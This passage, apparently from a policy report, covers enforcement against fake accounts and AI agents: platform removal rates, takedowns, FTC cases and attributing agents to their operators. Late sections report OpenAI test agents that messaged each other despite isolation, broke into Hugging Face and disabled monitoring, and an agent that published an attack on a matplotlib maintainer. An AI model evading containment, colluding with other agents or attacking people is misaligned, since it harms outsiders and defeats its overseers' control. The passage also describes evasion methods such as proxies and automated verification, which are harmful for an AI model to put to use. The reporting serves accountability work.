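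The sellers' accounts are also fairly crude. For the 2025 study, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared older spam bots with newer ones. The older bots mostly interact with one another, while the newer ones post less and leave relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people read them. A platform that removes half of the older bots may remove a much smaller share of the newer ones, which are closer to what an AI agent would produce.

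#### What the removed accounts leave behind

VKontakte removed 96% of the bot accounts, but 70% of the engagement remained. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. Some of those accounts may have been removed in the fifth week, after the engagement check, but the researchers confirm that likes and comments from deleted bots stayed up on VKontakte. A testimonial with 500 likes from bots would therefore look just as popular to a shopper after those accounts were deleted.

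TikTok's result is uncertain because the study gives the remaining engagement as 83% in its text but 68% in its results table. On either figure, TikTok removed a larger share of the engagement than of the accounts. That can be a reasonable choice when a platform isn't sure who runs an account.

Speed also matters because people see most posts soon after publication. Engagement that arrives on the first day and disappears in the fourth week has probably already done what the buyer wanted. In 2024 the sellers delivered about 96% of the engagement within 72 hours. In 2025 they delivered about 77%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that platforms were blocking more of it during delivery.

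#### Whether reporting helps

Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers reported a sample of the remaining fake accounts to each platform and waited five days. Facebook removed the most, nearly a quarter, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already removed the largest shares on their own, so the accounts left to report had survived weeks of fairly strict checks and were probably the hardest to recognise. This doesn't explain TikTok's result, because TikTok had removed only 4% on its own and then removed less than a quarter of the accounts reported to it.

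When the researchers contacted TikTok directly with a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake engagement from those posts but not from the rest. So TikTok could recognise the engagement once the researchers identified the posts, but ordinary users who report posts don't get the same attention.

### What it costs to replace an account

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also collected prices for ready-made fake accounts from three markets. These prices and the removal rates can be used to estimate what removals cost an operator. If an operator has *N* accounts, the platform removes a share *r* of them in five weeks, and a new account costs *p*, replacing the lost accounts costs *N* × *r* × *p*.

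On X, an operator with 1,000 accounts would lose 820 and could replace them for about €11, at 1.3 cents each. The kettle shop would lose about 33 of its 40 accounts and pay 43 cents to replace them.

Some operators need accounts that last, for example to sell followers who don't disappear within a month. An operator who wants 1,000 accounts left after five weeks must start with 1,000 / (1 − *r*), or about 5,600 on X. The last column of the table gives the cost of buying that many.

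| Platform | Price of one account | Replacing the losses from 1,000 accounts | Buying enough for 1,000 to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | €2 | €10 |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | €3 | €75 |
| X | 1.3 cents | €11 | €72 |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | €34 | €141 |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | €37 | €149 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | €64 | €258 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 cents | €686 | €17,875 |

X removed 82% of the fake accounts and TikTok only 4%, yet 1,000 lasting accounts cost about the same on both because a TikTok account initially costs more than five times as much. VKontakte is the only platform where removal would seriously hurt a small operator, since its accounts are expensive and its removal rate is very high. The VKontakte figure is also the least certain. If the true removal rate were 95% instead of 96%, the cost in the last column would be €14,300.

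These sums leave out the operator's time, the network connections that hide where the accounts come from, and any followers the old accounts had gained. They also depend on very low wholesale prices. At the Cambridge study's price of $0.10 for verifying an X account by phone, the 820 replacements would cost $82, which is still not much for a business.

Operators can also register accounts automatically instead of buying them from sellers. The Riga researchers built a program that bought phone and email verifications through APIs and used them to register accounts. It worked on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram, although X and Instagram usually presented a CAPTCHA that the researchers had to pay an outside service to solve. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automatically created accounts immediately. A removal rate measured on bought accounts doesn't count these suspensions, but they force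 operators to buy accounts or register them by hand.

Blocking sign-ups raises the price of accounts because sellers pass their higher costs on to buyers. Strict removal after a sale could lower the price, because buyers bear the loss and may pay less for each account if they expect to lose most of them. This might help explain why X's accounts cost so little even though X removes so many, but easy registration is probably the main reason.

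The price of the finished service is a better guide, because it has to cover the seller's losses. The researchers priced a standard package of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. In 2025 the package cost the most on X, where the price had clearly risen since the previous year, and the least on Bluesky, where all the fake engagement had stayed up. These prices roughly fit the idea that removing fake engagement makes it more expensive to supply. However, X's defences are uneven, and €10 would still buy 156,000 fake views there.

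### Removing a whole network

When a platform removes accounts one at a time, the operator can compare the removed accounts with the surviving ones and change whatever led to the removals. Investigators can avoid this by mapping the whole network first and then removing it all at once.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a commercial operation based in Israel that ran pages and Instagram accounts posing as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in several countries. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI company's API to write fitting comments under these main accounts' posts and make them look popular. The operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child". If Meta had removed only the automated commenters, the operators could have bought more and attached them to the same main accounts. Meta instead removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram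 accounts together. About 248,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, though some of these followers may also have been fake.

Investigators work out how far a network extends by looking for things its accounts share. In a gift-card fraud with more than 500,000 accounts and pages, a few devices controlled a very large number of accounts that claimed to be in many different countries. The operators had also put coded strings in their posts, apparently to track which posts worked, and anyone who noticed the strings could use them to identify the network.

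Other accounts have done nothing that investigators could link. Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that had hardly posted or made any connections. Meta believes somebody was storing them until they looked old enough to pass as genuine. Their names helped give them away. A program had strung Hindi letters together without regard for how the language works, producing the equivalent of "SSSSS KKKKK". At the Riga study's price of 8.6 cents each, the accounts would have been worth about €49,000, and probably more once they had aged. A language model could easily have supplied believable names, so names like these may not remain a useful clue.

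The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its importance. A pro-Russian operation run from France and Spain had 38 accounts and pages, but about 184,000 accounts followed its pages. The dormant accounts from Pakistan were 15,000 times as numerous but had almost no audience. According to what Meta told the UK committee, all six influence networks in its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had about 2,150 accounts in total, too few to change the company's rounded figure of 1.1 billion.

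#### How operators come back

Meta concluded in its August 2026 report that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Its main example is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates news websites and that Meta has been removing since 2022. The campaign's daily activity on Meta's platforms stopped suddenly in late January 2026. The campaign returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, ahead of its election. By late May it was targeting France and Germany again. Meanwhile, organisations behind it had started several smaller campaigns in Armenia, Moldova and elsewhere, using different tactics.

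Some operators prepare for their accounts to be removed. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept accounts in reserve and gave each of its invented news brands separate staff and devices, so that the discovery of one would not expose the others. A Russian network created pages months before the Hungarian election, filled some with ordinary news and renamed them just before the campaign. But it renamed them all at the same time, and platforms can easily look for that kind of coordination.

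The audience is the operator's main lasting loss when a platform removes an account. A page with 184,000 followers may take months to rebuild. AI makes part of that work easier. Every influence network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some form, and some had invented people with photographs, videos and published research. An operator who keeps the files and instructions can bring such a character back under a new name in an afternoon, but still has to attract new followers or buy fake ones.

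Removal does more damage when other companies act at the same time. In May 2026, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups connected to scam centres in Southeast Asia. Meanwhile, Coinbase froze over $3 million in cryptocurrency, Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet terminals, and Thai police arrested 63 people. Those operators had to replace money, internet connections and staff as well as accounts. In October, Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) announced a larger operation against West African scam networks, with 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries. By then, Meta had already seen signs that pressure in Southeast Asia was pushing scam centres into new countries rather than closing them.

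Nearly all of this evidence comes from Meta, which decides what to investigate and judges its own results. Outsiders cannot check its report that it usually blocks Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. Meta does publish technical details of the influence networks so that researchers and other platforms can search for the same operators. It aims to report every influence network it removes, but it publishes only some of its scam cases, so nobody can use them to calculate how often scam networks return.

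### Four better measures

#### Time to removal

Platforms should publish how long fake accounts operate before removal, counted from the first public post. If one platform removes the shop's 40 accounts after an hour and another removes them after 30 days, both report 40 removals. But at 50 posts per account per day, the first platform has let through roughly 80 posts about kettles and the second 60,000.

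The average time to removal would hide the accounts that matter most, because millions of accounts that last a few minutes would outweigh the thousands that last for months. A platform could report how many fake accounts it removed within an hour, a day, a week and a month of their first post, along with how many people saw their posts. This measure still covers only accounts that the platform eventually finds, so a platform that caught half of its bots in ten minutes and never found the rest would still score very well.

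#### Survival

Measuring survival fills that gap because it starts with accounts already known to be fake. Outsiders buy or create a sample of accounts and check how many are still active after a day, a week, a month and a year. The longer checks are worthwhile. In 2024, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk rechecked accounts that the centre had reported to platforms in 2022. About 11% of those on X were still active, compared with between 82% and 95% on YouTube and TikTok.

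The sample should include more than cheap spam bots. Researchers could add a few AI-run accounts that post rarely and reply to real people. Given what happened on r/changemyview, they would need the platform's consent and strict limits on what the accounts may say. Any platform can remove fake accounts sooner by banning more users overall, so survival figures should appear beside an estimate of wrongful bans.

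#### Return rate

The return rate is the share of removed networks that reappear within a fixed period, such as 90 days. Doppelganger, which came back after about a month, would count as a return. The rate would be more useful alongside the size of the new network's audience compared with the old one's and the time the platform took to find the new network. A removal would still be a partial success if the network returned but reached nobody.

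A platform can count only the returning operators it recognises, so its measured return rate falls when they disguise themselves better. Independent researchers could correct some of this undercount by searching for the old network's web domains, images and habits, both on the platform and on other services. If a kettle shop moved its campaign of invented praise from a social network to a review site, the social network would record a return rate of zero even though shoppers were still reading the same praise.

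#### Replacement price

Researchers can track the prices of accounts and engagement without the platforms' help, provided that they compare similar products. A month-old account with a verified phone number is a different product from a newly registered one. The most informative price would be for engagement that remains after 30 days, because the seller has to factor in what the platform removes.

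Account prices also change for reasons unrelated to enforcement, such as a glut of cheap phone numbers or a new competitor. A rise on one platform alone is therefore better evidence that its enforcement is working than a rise on every platform. The operator of an agent that registers its own accounts never buys finished ones, so the relevant prices are those of phone verifications, CAPTCHA solving and network connections.

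## Acting through regulators and courts

Meta has been removing Doppelganger's accounts since 2022, but it can't fine the people who run the campaign, demand their emails or take over their servers. A regulator or court can do all of that if it has jurisdiction over the person, company or equipment involved.

In the United States, the authorities have mostly relied on laws that do not mention bots. Congress legislated on automated ticket buying in 2016, but it had passed no law governing automation on social networks when Stricklin (2020) surveyed the rules in *Social Media Bots*, written for the research organisation CNA.

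### Devumi

In October 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its first case over fake followers, against Devumi and its owner, German Calas. Devumi's stock of automated accounts had helped prompt California's bot law. *Keeping It Real*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, lists more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers and more than 32,000 sales of YouTube views.

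The FTC alleged that Devumi had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. It could not accuse the company of deceiving the customers themselves, because they knew what they were buying. If a musician buys 50,000 followers and shows the total to a concert promoter, the promoter is the one misled, and the seller is liable for supplying the means. Under this theory, the FTC does not have to work out which accounts are automated, the hardest part of a platform's job, when the seller advertises them as a product.

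The defendant was just as easy to find, because Devumi was a registered company with a website and a named owner, and *The New York Times* had already investigated it. The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The order imposed a $2.5 million judgment on Calas, the amount the FTC alleged Devumi or its parent company had paid him, according to FTC wording republished by FoolProof. He had to pay only $250,000, and the FTC suspended the rest because the defendants could not afford it, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2019). Search Engine Journal put Devumi's revenue at about $15 million, citing the *Times*, and reported a separate $50,000 settlement with New York's attorney general. The two payments total about 2% of that revenue.

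According to Davis & Gilbert (2019), the order also banned Devumi and Calas from selling social media influence to users of any third-party platform and from helping others misrepresent their influence. Twitter could only have banned them from its own platform. However, Devumi had already closed by the time of the order, and another law firm, Paul, Weiss (2019), noted that technology reporters were still finding "plenty of places" to buy fake followers that same week.

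In 2019 the FTC generally could not fine a first offender for ordinary deception, but a rule in force since October 2024 prohibits fake testimonials and the commercial sale or purchase of fake followers, and allows a civil penalty for each knowing violation. The kettle shop's posts from invented customers would break that rule whether a model or a person wrote them.

### Ticket buyers and the BOTS Act

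The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act makes it illegal to get around a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules on buying order. Reselling tickets obtained this way is also illegal if the reseller took part in the evasion or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

Despite its name, the Act doesn't require proof that software bought anything. The broker Key Investment Group sued the FTC in July 2025 to block an investigation, arguing that it had not used bots, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits* (2025). The FTC sued the company a month later. Not using bots is a weak defence under the Act's wording. A better one would be that buying through several accounts breaks a seller's rules without bypassing any technology.

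#### How Elite Events bought 86,869 tickets

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 27 July against Elite Events and Tickets, a broker in Georgia, most of the supposed bots were people. Elite recruited hundreds of buyers, whom it called pullers, many of them in Egypt and the Philippines. One puller opened 28 Ticketmaster accounts with 28 email addresses. Elite supplied virtual credit cards that generated a new number for each account or purchase, and proxies that made a buyer in the Philippines appear to be in the United States. It also used browsers that could keep many accounts logged in at once.

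These measures defeated Ticketmaster's checks for shared names, cards and network addresses, which are much like the checks social networks use to link accounts. For one Tate McRae concert with a limit of between four and eight tickets, Elite used at least 55 accounts to buy 409 tickets, or about seven per account, so an individual account might have looked like an ordinary fan's.

The FTC alleged that Elite exceeded the limits at 2,431 events between July 2022 and August 2025, acquired 86,869 tickets for them and made more than $3.5 million in profit. The FTC's evidence came largely from the company's own messages. In one email, the co-owner Aaron Fera told more than 50 people to "buy all we can" and to use a new account, card and email address if they had already bought tickets to the same show. In another, he said everyone would need proxies because accounts were "getting busted". The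 two owners boasted about the business in a CBS documentary in April 2025. Afterwards, according to the complaint, they destroyed copies of a promotional video for one of the browsers.

A platform would have seen only the accounts, but the FTC could use the emails to show who had directed the buying and that they knew they were evading the limits. The FTC has to establish that knowledge before it can collect a civil penalty. A broker that replaced its pullers with AI agents would send fewer incriminating emails to staff, though its instructions to the agents could provide the same evidence if somebody kept them.

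Elite and its owners settled for a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $300,000 because they could not pay. The full sum becomes due if they lied about their finances. The order permanently bans them from using multiple accounts or network addresses to get around ticket limits, and from paying with cards that are not in one of the two owners' names. The hundreds of pullers were not defendants, so the ban does not name them.

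#### Other brokers, and Ticketmaster

The first BOTS Act cases came in January 2021, more than four years after Congress passed the law. Three New York ticket brokers, who had allegedly used automated software, agreed to a judgment of over $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest (FTC). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) lists no other enforcement of the Act until 2025, when the FTC filed two suits following an executive order by President Trump.

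One of those suits was against Key Investment Group. According to Meadowlands Media's report on the complaint, Ticketmaster had linked more than 3,100 active fictitious accounts to the company by September 2018, and the total eventually passed 13,000. The FTC sued in August 2025, almost seven years after Ticketmaster had detected many of the accounts and identified their operator.

In the other suit, the FTC accuses Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, of enabling brokers and profiting from the resales. In September 2026 a judge ruled that Ticketmaster must face the claims (Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation replied in October that the FTC was distorting the Act and punishing Ticketmaster for what brokers had done to it. If the FTC wins, a platform that profits from accounts it knows are breaking its limits could face penalties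 for leaving them open. California's legislature removed a duty with a similar purpose from its 2018 bot bill.

In the most recent and by far the largest case, the Justice Department announced a complaint on 15 October 2026 against REPS & Company, a San Diego ticket broker, and three of its executives. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) gives the main allegations: since 2022, REPS had spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets and made at least $120.8 million in profit, and it used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to one Beyoncé concert, or roughly six per account. Two days after the announcement, WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reported that REPS had not publicly responded.

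### Taking over a Russian bot farm's domains

Suing the operator is of little use when the operator works for a foreign intelligence service. In July 2024 the Justice Department instead targeted a Russian bot farm's infrastructure, seizing two domain names and obtaining warrants to search 968 accounts on X.

The Justice Department said that an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised the development of the software, called Meliorator, and that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later led the operation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Meliorator used AI to help create and run fake online personas. One of them, a supposed resident of Minneapolis, posted a video of Vladimir Putin justifying Russia's actions in Ukraine.

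The operators ran their own email servers on the domains, so their software could automatically read the confirmation codes X sent when they registered accounts. Once the US government controlled the domains, the operators could no longer receive codes or reset passwords at addresses on them, though they could still buy another domain for a few dollars and start again.

Running a covert propaganda account is not generally a crime in the United States, and a prosecution based on what the accounts posted would have raised free-speech questions. The Justice Department avoided those questions by relying on sanctions law. The FSB was under US sanctions, so its use of domains registered with an American company violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the payments for them violated money-laundering law. To seize the domains, the government needed only to show a judge probable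 cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

X voluntarily suspended the accounts for breaking its terms. The Justice Department announced no arrests, and Meliorator's operators in Russia kept their copies of the program. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a technical description of it so that other platforms could look for it, and warned that its developers probably intended to extend it beyond X.

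### Coreflood and the stop command

In 2011 the US government went further and stopped a malicious program called Coreflood on other people's computers. Coreflood recorded keystrokes and stole banking passwords. It had infected more than two million computers, most of them without their owners' knowledge. The infected computers formed a botnet, a group of machines that take orders from a central server. Botnets differ from the social media bots in the rest of this history, but they raise the same question of how to stop software whose operator won't cooperate.

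The Justice Department filed a civil suit in Connecticut against 13 "John Doe" defendants accused of running a botnet. The suit relied on two federal statutes that let a court order an end to continuing fraud and to the illegal interception of communications. The court did not need to know who the operators were. It issued a temporary order in April 2011 without telling them in advance, since a warning would have given them time to move the botnet.

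The operation worked as follows:

1. Under separate warrants, the authorities seized five servers that controlled the botnet and 29 domain names that infected computers used to find their instructions.
2. The court's order let the government redirect those domains to substitute servers run by the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit organisation.
3. When an infected computer contacted a substitute server, the server checked whether its network address appeared to be in the United States.
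4. If it did, the server sent the command that Coreflood's own authors had written to make the program exit.
5. The server logged the network address and the time, so that internet providers could find the owners and tell them about the infection.

The order let the government use this access to stop Coreflood, but not to read or copy files on the infected computers. The command went only to machines that seemed to be in the United States, and owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. The order was temporary, so the government had to return to court to continue, and the judge extended it in late April.

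The exit command ended the running program but did not delete its files or the setting that launched it whenever Windows started. After a reboot, Coreflood ran again, contacted the substitute server and received another command to exit. If the government had turned off its servers after a week, the program would have kept running after the next reboot, with no working server to contact until the operators regained control.

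Stopping the program temporarily also gave antivirus companies time to identify and remove its latest version. Coreflood's operators had regularly updated the program to evade detection, but they could no longer send updates once the control servers were gone.

Contacts from infected computers in the United States fell from almost 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 on 22 April. Some of that drop came from removing Coreflood and some from the exit command, because a stopped program makes no contact until the computer reboots. The FBI asked owners for written consent before sending a command to uninstall Coreflood permanently. About two dozen organisations agreed, covering around 19,000 computers.

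A technologist at EFF objected at the time that nobody could be certain what a command would do on other people's machines. The risk was real, since an infected computer might have been running hospital equipment, but leaving Coreflood in place was also known to expose passwords to theft. The government reduced the risk by using an existing command that it had tested and by asking for consent before making permanent changes.

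This method could stop Coreflood because Coreflood fetched its commands from known addresses and had an exit command. The program that runs the kettle agent has no exit command unless its owner wrote one.

### X's badges and data

In December 2025 the European Commission ruled for the first time that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue verification badge was deceptive because anyone could pay for one without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it prohibits interface designs that deceive them. At the $8 a month X charged when it began selling badges, the kettle shop could have made all 40 customers look verified for $320 a month.

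The €120 million fine also covered X's obstruction of researchers and a third breach, less related to bots, concerning its advertising archive. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the badges and 90 to submit a plan on data and advertising. It challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

The Commission's decision against X addressed a misleading sign of authenticity and a shortage of outsiders able to study bots, both of which help undisclosed bots survive. It did not remove any bots itself. A platform could not have brought this kind of case, because the platform was the defendant. But the Commission took two years to reach a decision after opening its investigation in December 2023, and the remedy still depended on X changing its product.

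### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit is about agents that acted against their operator's wishes.

Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prosecutors would also use to enforce SB 1001. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices while developing models it knew to be dangerous. His second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

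Under either theory, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's safeguards or its statements about them were inadequate, but not that the company intended the attack. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Both theories avoid the main weakness of SB 1001, which doesn't cover an operator whose agent deceives people without being told to.

The claim about misleading statements looks stronger than the nuisance claim because it can rest on comparing documents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta would still have to show that the gap misled people. OpenAI might answer that many incidents were trivial or that it never promised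 a full list.

For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show that an attack on one company harmed the public. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. That paint was already on the walls of many houses, whereas much of the danger Bonta describes is what future agents might do.

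Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from its conduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each person who relied on a misleading safety statement, they could reach billions of dollars. The injunction may matter more than the penalties, because a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its agents. Bonta has to ask a court to halt an AI system, though legislators have proposed giving regulators the power to do so directly.

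OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. A problem shared by other labs is a reason for common rules instead of a suit against one company, but it is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own practices. Bonta also cites OpenAI's publications about agents that disabled monitoring, and other labs may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky.

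At the start of December 2026 the case was still at its first stage, and the court had not ruled on any of the allegations.

### Speed, proof and reach

| Case | Time taken | What the authority had to show | Reach across borders | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devumi | 21 months from the newspaper investigation to the settlement | That it supplied the means of deception; never tested at trial | A US company and owner | Devumi had already closed; the owner may not return to the trade |
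| Elite Events | Four years from the first alleged purchases | Evasion of controls, and knowledge of it for a penalty; never tested at trial | US owners, but not the overseas pullers | The owners' use of multiple accounts, if they obey |
| Russian bot farm | About two years from the start of development | Probable cause, to a judge | .com domains, which a US company manages | Email for the accounts; X suspended the accounts |
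| Coreflood | Days, once in court, after years of infections | Continuing fraud and interception | Stop command sent only to US machines | The program, until each reboot |
| X | Two years from opening to decision | An intentional or negligent breach of the Digital Services Act | X's service in the EU | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI | Four months from break-in to lawsuit | Unlawful, unfair or misleading practices, or a public nuisance | A California company | Nothing so far |

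Action against infrastructure was the quickest route once it reached a judge, because the government did not first have to identify an operator or win a case against one, but its effect was also the most temporary. The lawsuits took longer, but they can bind a person who would otherwise open new accounts the next day. All of these routes would have been too slow to stop a month-long campaign like the kettle shop's.

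US authorities can disrupt a foreign operator more easily when it uses an American domain, card or server, but penalizing the people behind it is still hard when they are abroad. The FTC could reach Elite's owners in Georgia but would struggle to collect from a puller in Egypt. The Justice Department could seize the FSB's domains but could not arrest its officers.

### Whether a few cases deter anyone

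Settlements under the BOTS Act have been far smaller than the penalties the statute allows. The maximum is about $53,000 per violation, so Elite could have faced about $129 million if a court had counted one violation for each of the 2,431 events in its case. It settled for $300,000, less than 9% of its alleged profit. A broker who expected the same terms and a one-in-five chance of a lawsuit would expect enforcement to cost less than 2% of profits, plus lawyers' fees.

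A broker might still fear the rest of the order. Breaking a permanent ban can lead to contempt of court, and the owners can't escape by forming a new company because the bans apply to them personally. The bans probably deter people who have been caught once, but there is little evidence that they deter others. REPS allegedly bought its 18.5 million tickets after the FTC had announced a $31 million judgment against three of its competitors, and in 2025, six years after the Devumi case, the Riga researchers could still buy a fake Instagram account for less than a cent.

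More frequent cases would probably deter more violations than larger penalties that defendants can't pay. The FTC could bring cases sooner if ticket sellers and social networks shared what they already know, as Ticketmaster's seven-year-old list of accounts suggests. Companies with money are easier to deter than small sellers. REPS allegedly made $120.8 million, so a court could impose a penalty large enough to leave it worse off than if it had obeyed the limits.

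## Tracing an agent to its operator

A court can penalise an operator only after someone has identified it. Devumi was easy to identify because it traded openly, but an AI agent may give no sign of who runs it. Evidence linking the agent to its operator usually exists, but different companies hold different parts of it.

### The attribution gap

Attribution means linking observed behaviour to the operator responsible for it. In the kettle campaign, the social network has the posts and the model provider has the shop's account details, but the network can't tell from the posts which provider to ask. The provider is unlikely to notice the campaign on its own, because a request for a cheerful kettle review looks like ordinary advertising work. Even if the network guessed the right provider, the provider would have to find one customer's sessions among perhaps millions running at the same time.

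Chocron and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They accept that human attackers create the same problem, and that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, network logs and payment records. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them.

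### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI both operated the agents and provided their model in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, over which California later sued it. Although OpenAI held the agents' logs, it didn't recognise them as its own until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had designed the test to keep them apart.

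OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to a run of the same test, in which agents were exchanging messages without permission, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand its significance. The tests resumed on 7 July. Nobody outside OpenAI could have intervened at that stage, because nobody outside knew anything was wrong.

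The agents were active in Hugging Face's production systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but its systems did not combine the alerts or give them enough priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Many of the agents had stopped early on Sunday because their test runs ended, but Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the runs ended.

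Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether a company was hosting that model. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

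On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems. Its staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, before they had connected the activity with Hugging Face. They were responding to what the agents were doing to OpenAI, and might have left the agents running longer if they had attacked only outsiders.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to the agents on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

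| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew | Who could have stopped the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing | Agents in a test were communicating without permission | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Separate alerts, then an intrusion | Nothing about the attack | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI, everywhere |
| 16–17 July | An AI agent system was responsible, model unknown | Hugging Face's public announcement | OpenAI, if it had known they were its own |
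| 19 July | No link to OpenAI yet | Agents were attacking its research systems | OpenAI, which began to do so |
| 20 July | The stolen credentials matched | The same | OpenAI, which blocked the test completely |

The account of what OpenAI knew, and when, comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' transcripts, but their investigation did not cover the company's response.

The credentials were useful evidence because they were long, unique strings that appeared in both companies' records. Hugging Face could in principle have sent the stolen credentials to every large model provider on 13 July and asked each to search its logs for them. Once Hugging Face had replaced the credentials, a thief could no longer have used them, but providers could still have searched for them. No standard procedure existed for such a request, and a provider might have searched only its customers'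 sessions and overlooked its internal tests.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account run by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then linked to a blog post it had published attacking him (Willison, 2026).

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, called the agent untraceable. He reconstructed its activity from GitHub's public records and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the hit piece eight hours in. This pattern suggested that software was running the account, but it did not help him identify the owner. The hours when an account is active can sometimes suggest where a person lives, but this agent spent much of its time responding to other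 people, so its busy hours mostly reflected theirs.

Shambaugh publicly asked the agent's owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership, a claimant had to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good test because it establishes control of the agent without revealing a name.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment". They published an explanation on the agent's blog, which was some evidence that they controlled the agent, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything it did.

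Nobody traced the operator, who came forward six days after the attack but never gave a name. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. The program may have stopped too, but the account's inactivity doesn't prove that it did.

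Even knowing the operator's name would not have settled who was to blame for the post. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions to attack him, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while posing as an agent. A model provider's logs might have resolved this, because an order to attack him would probably have appeared in the text sent to the model. But no provider could tell which of its accounts to examine.

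### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose putting a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, then asking model providers which of their sessions received it. They call the marker a canary. Their protocol has five parties:

- The **agent** reads the marker.
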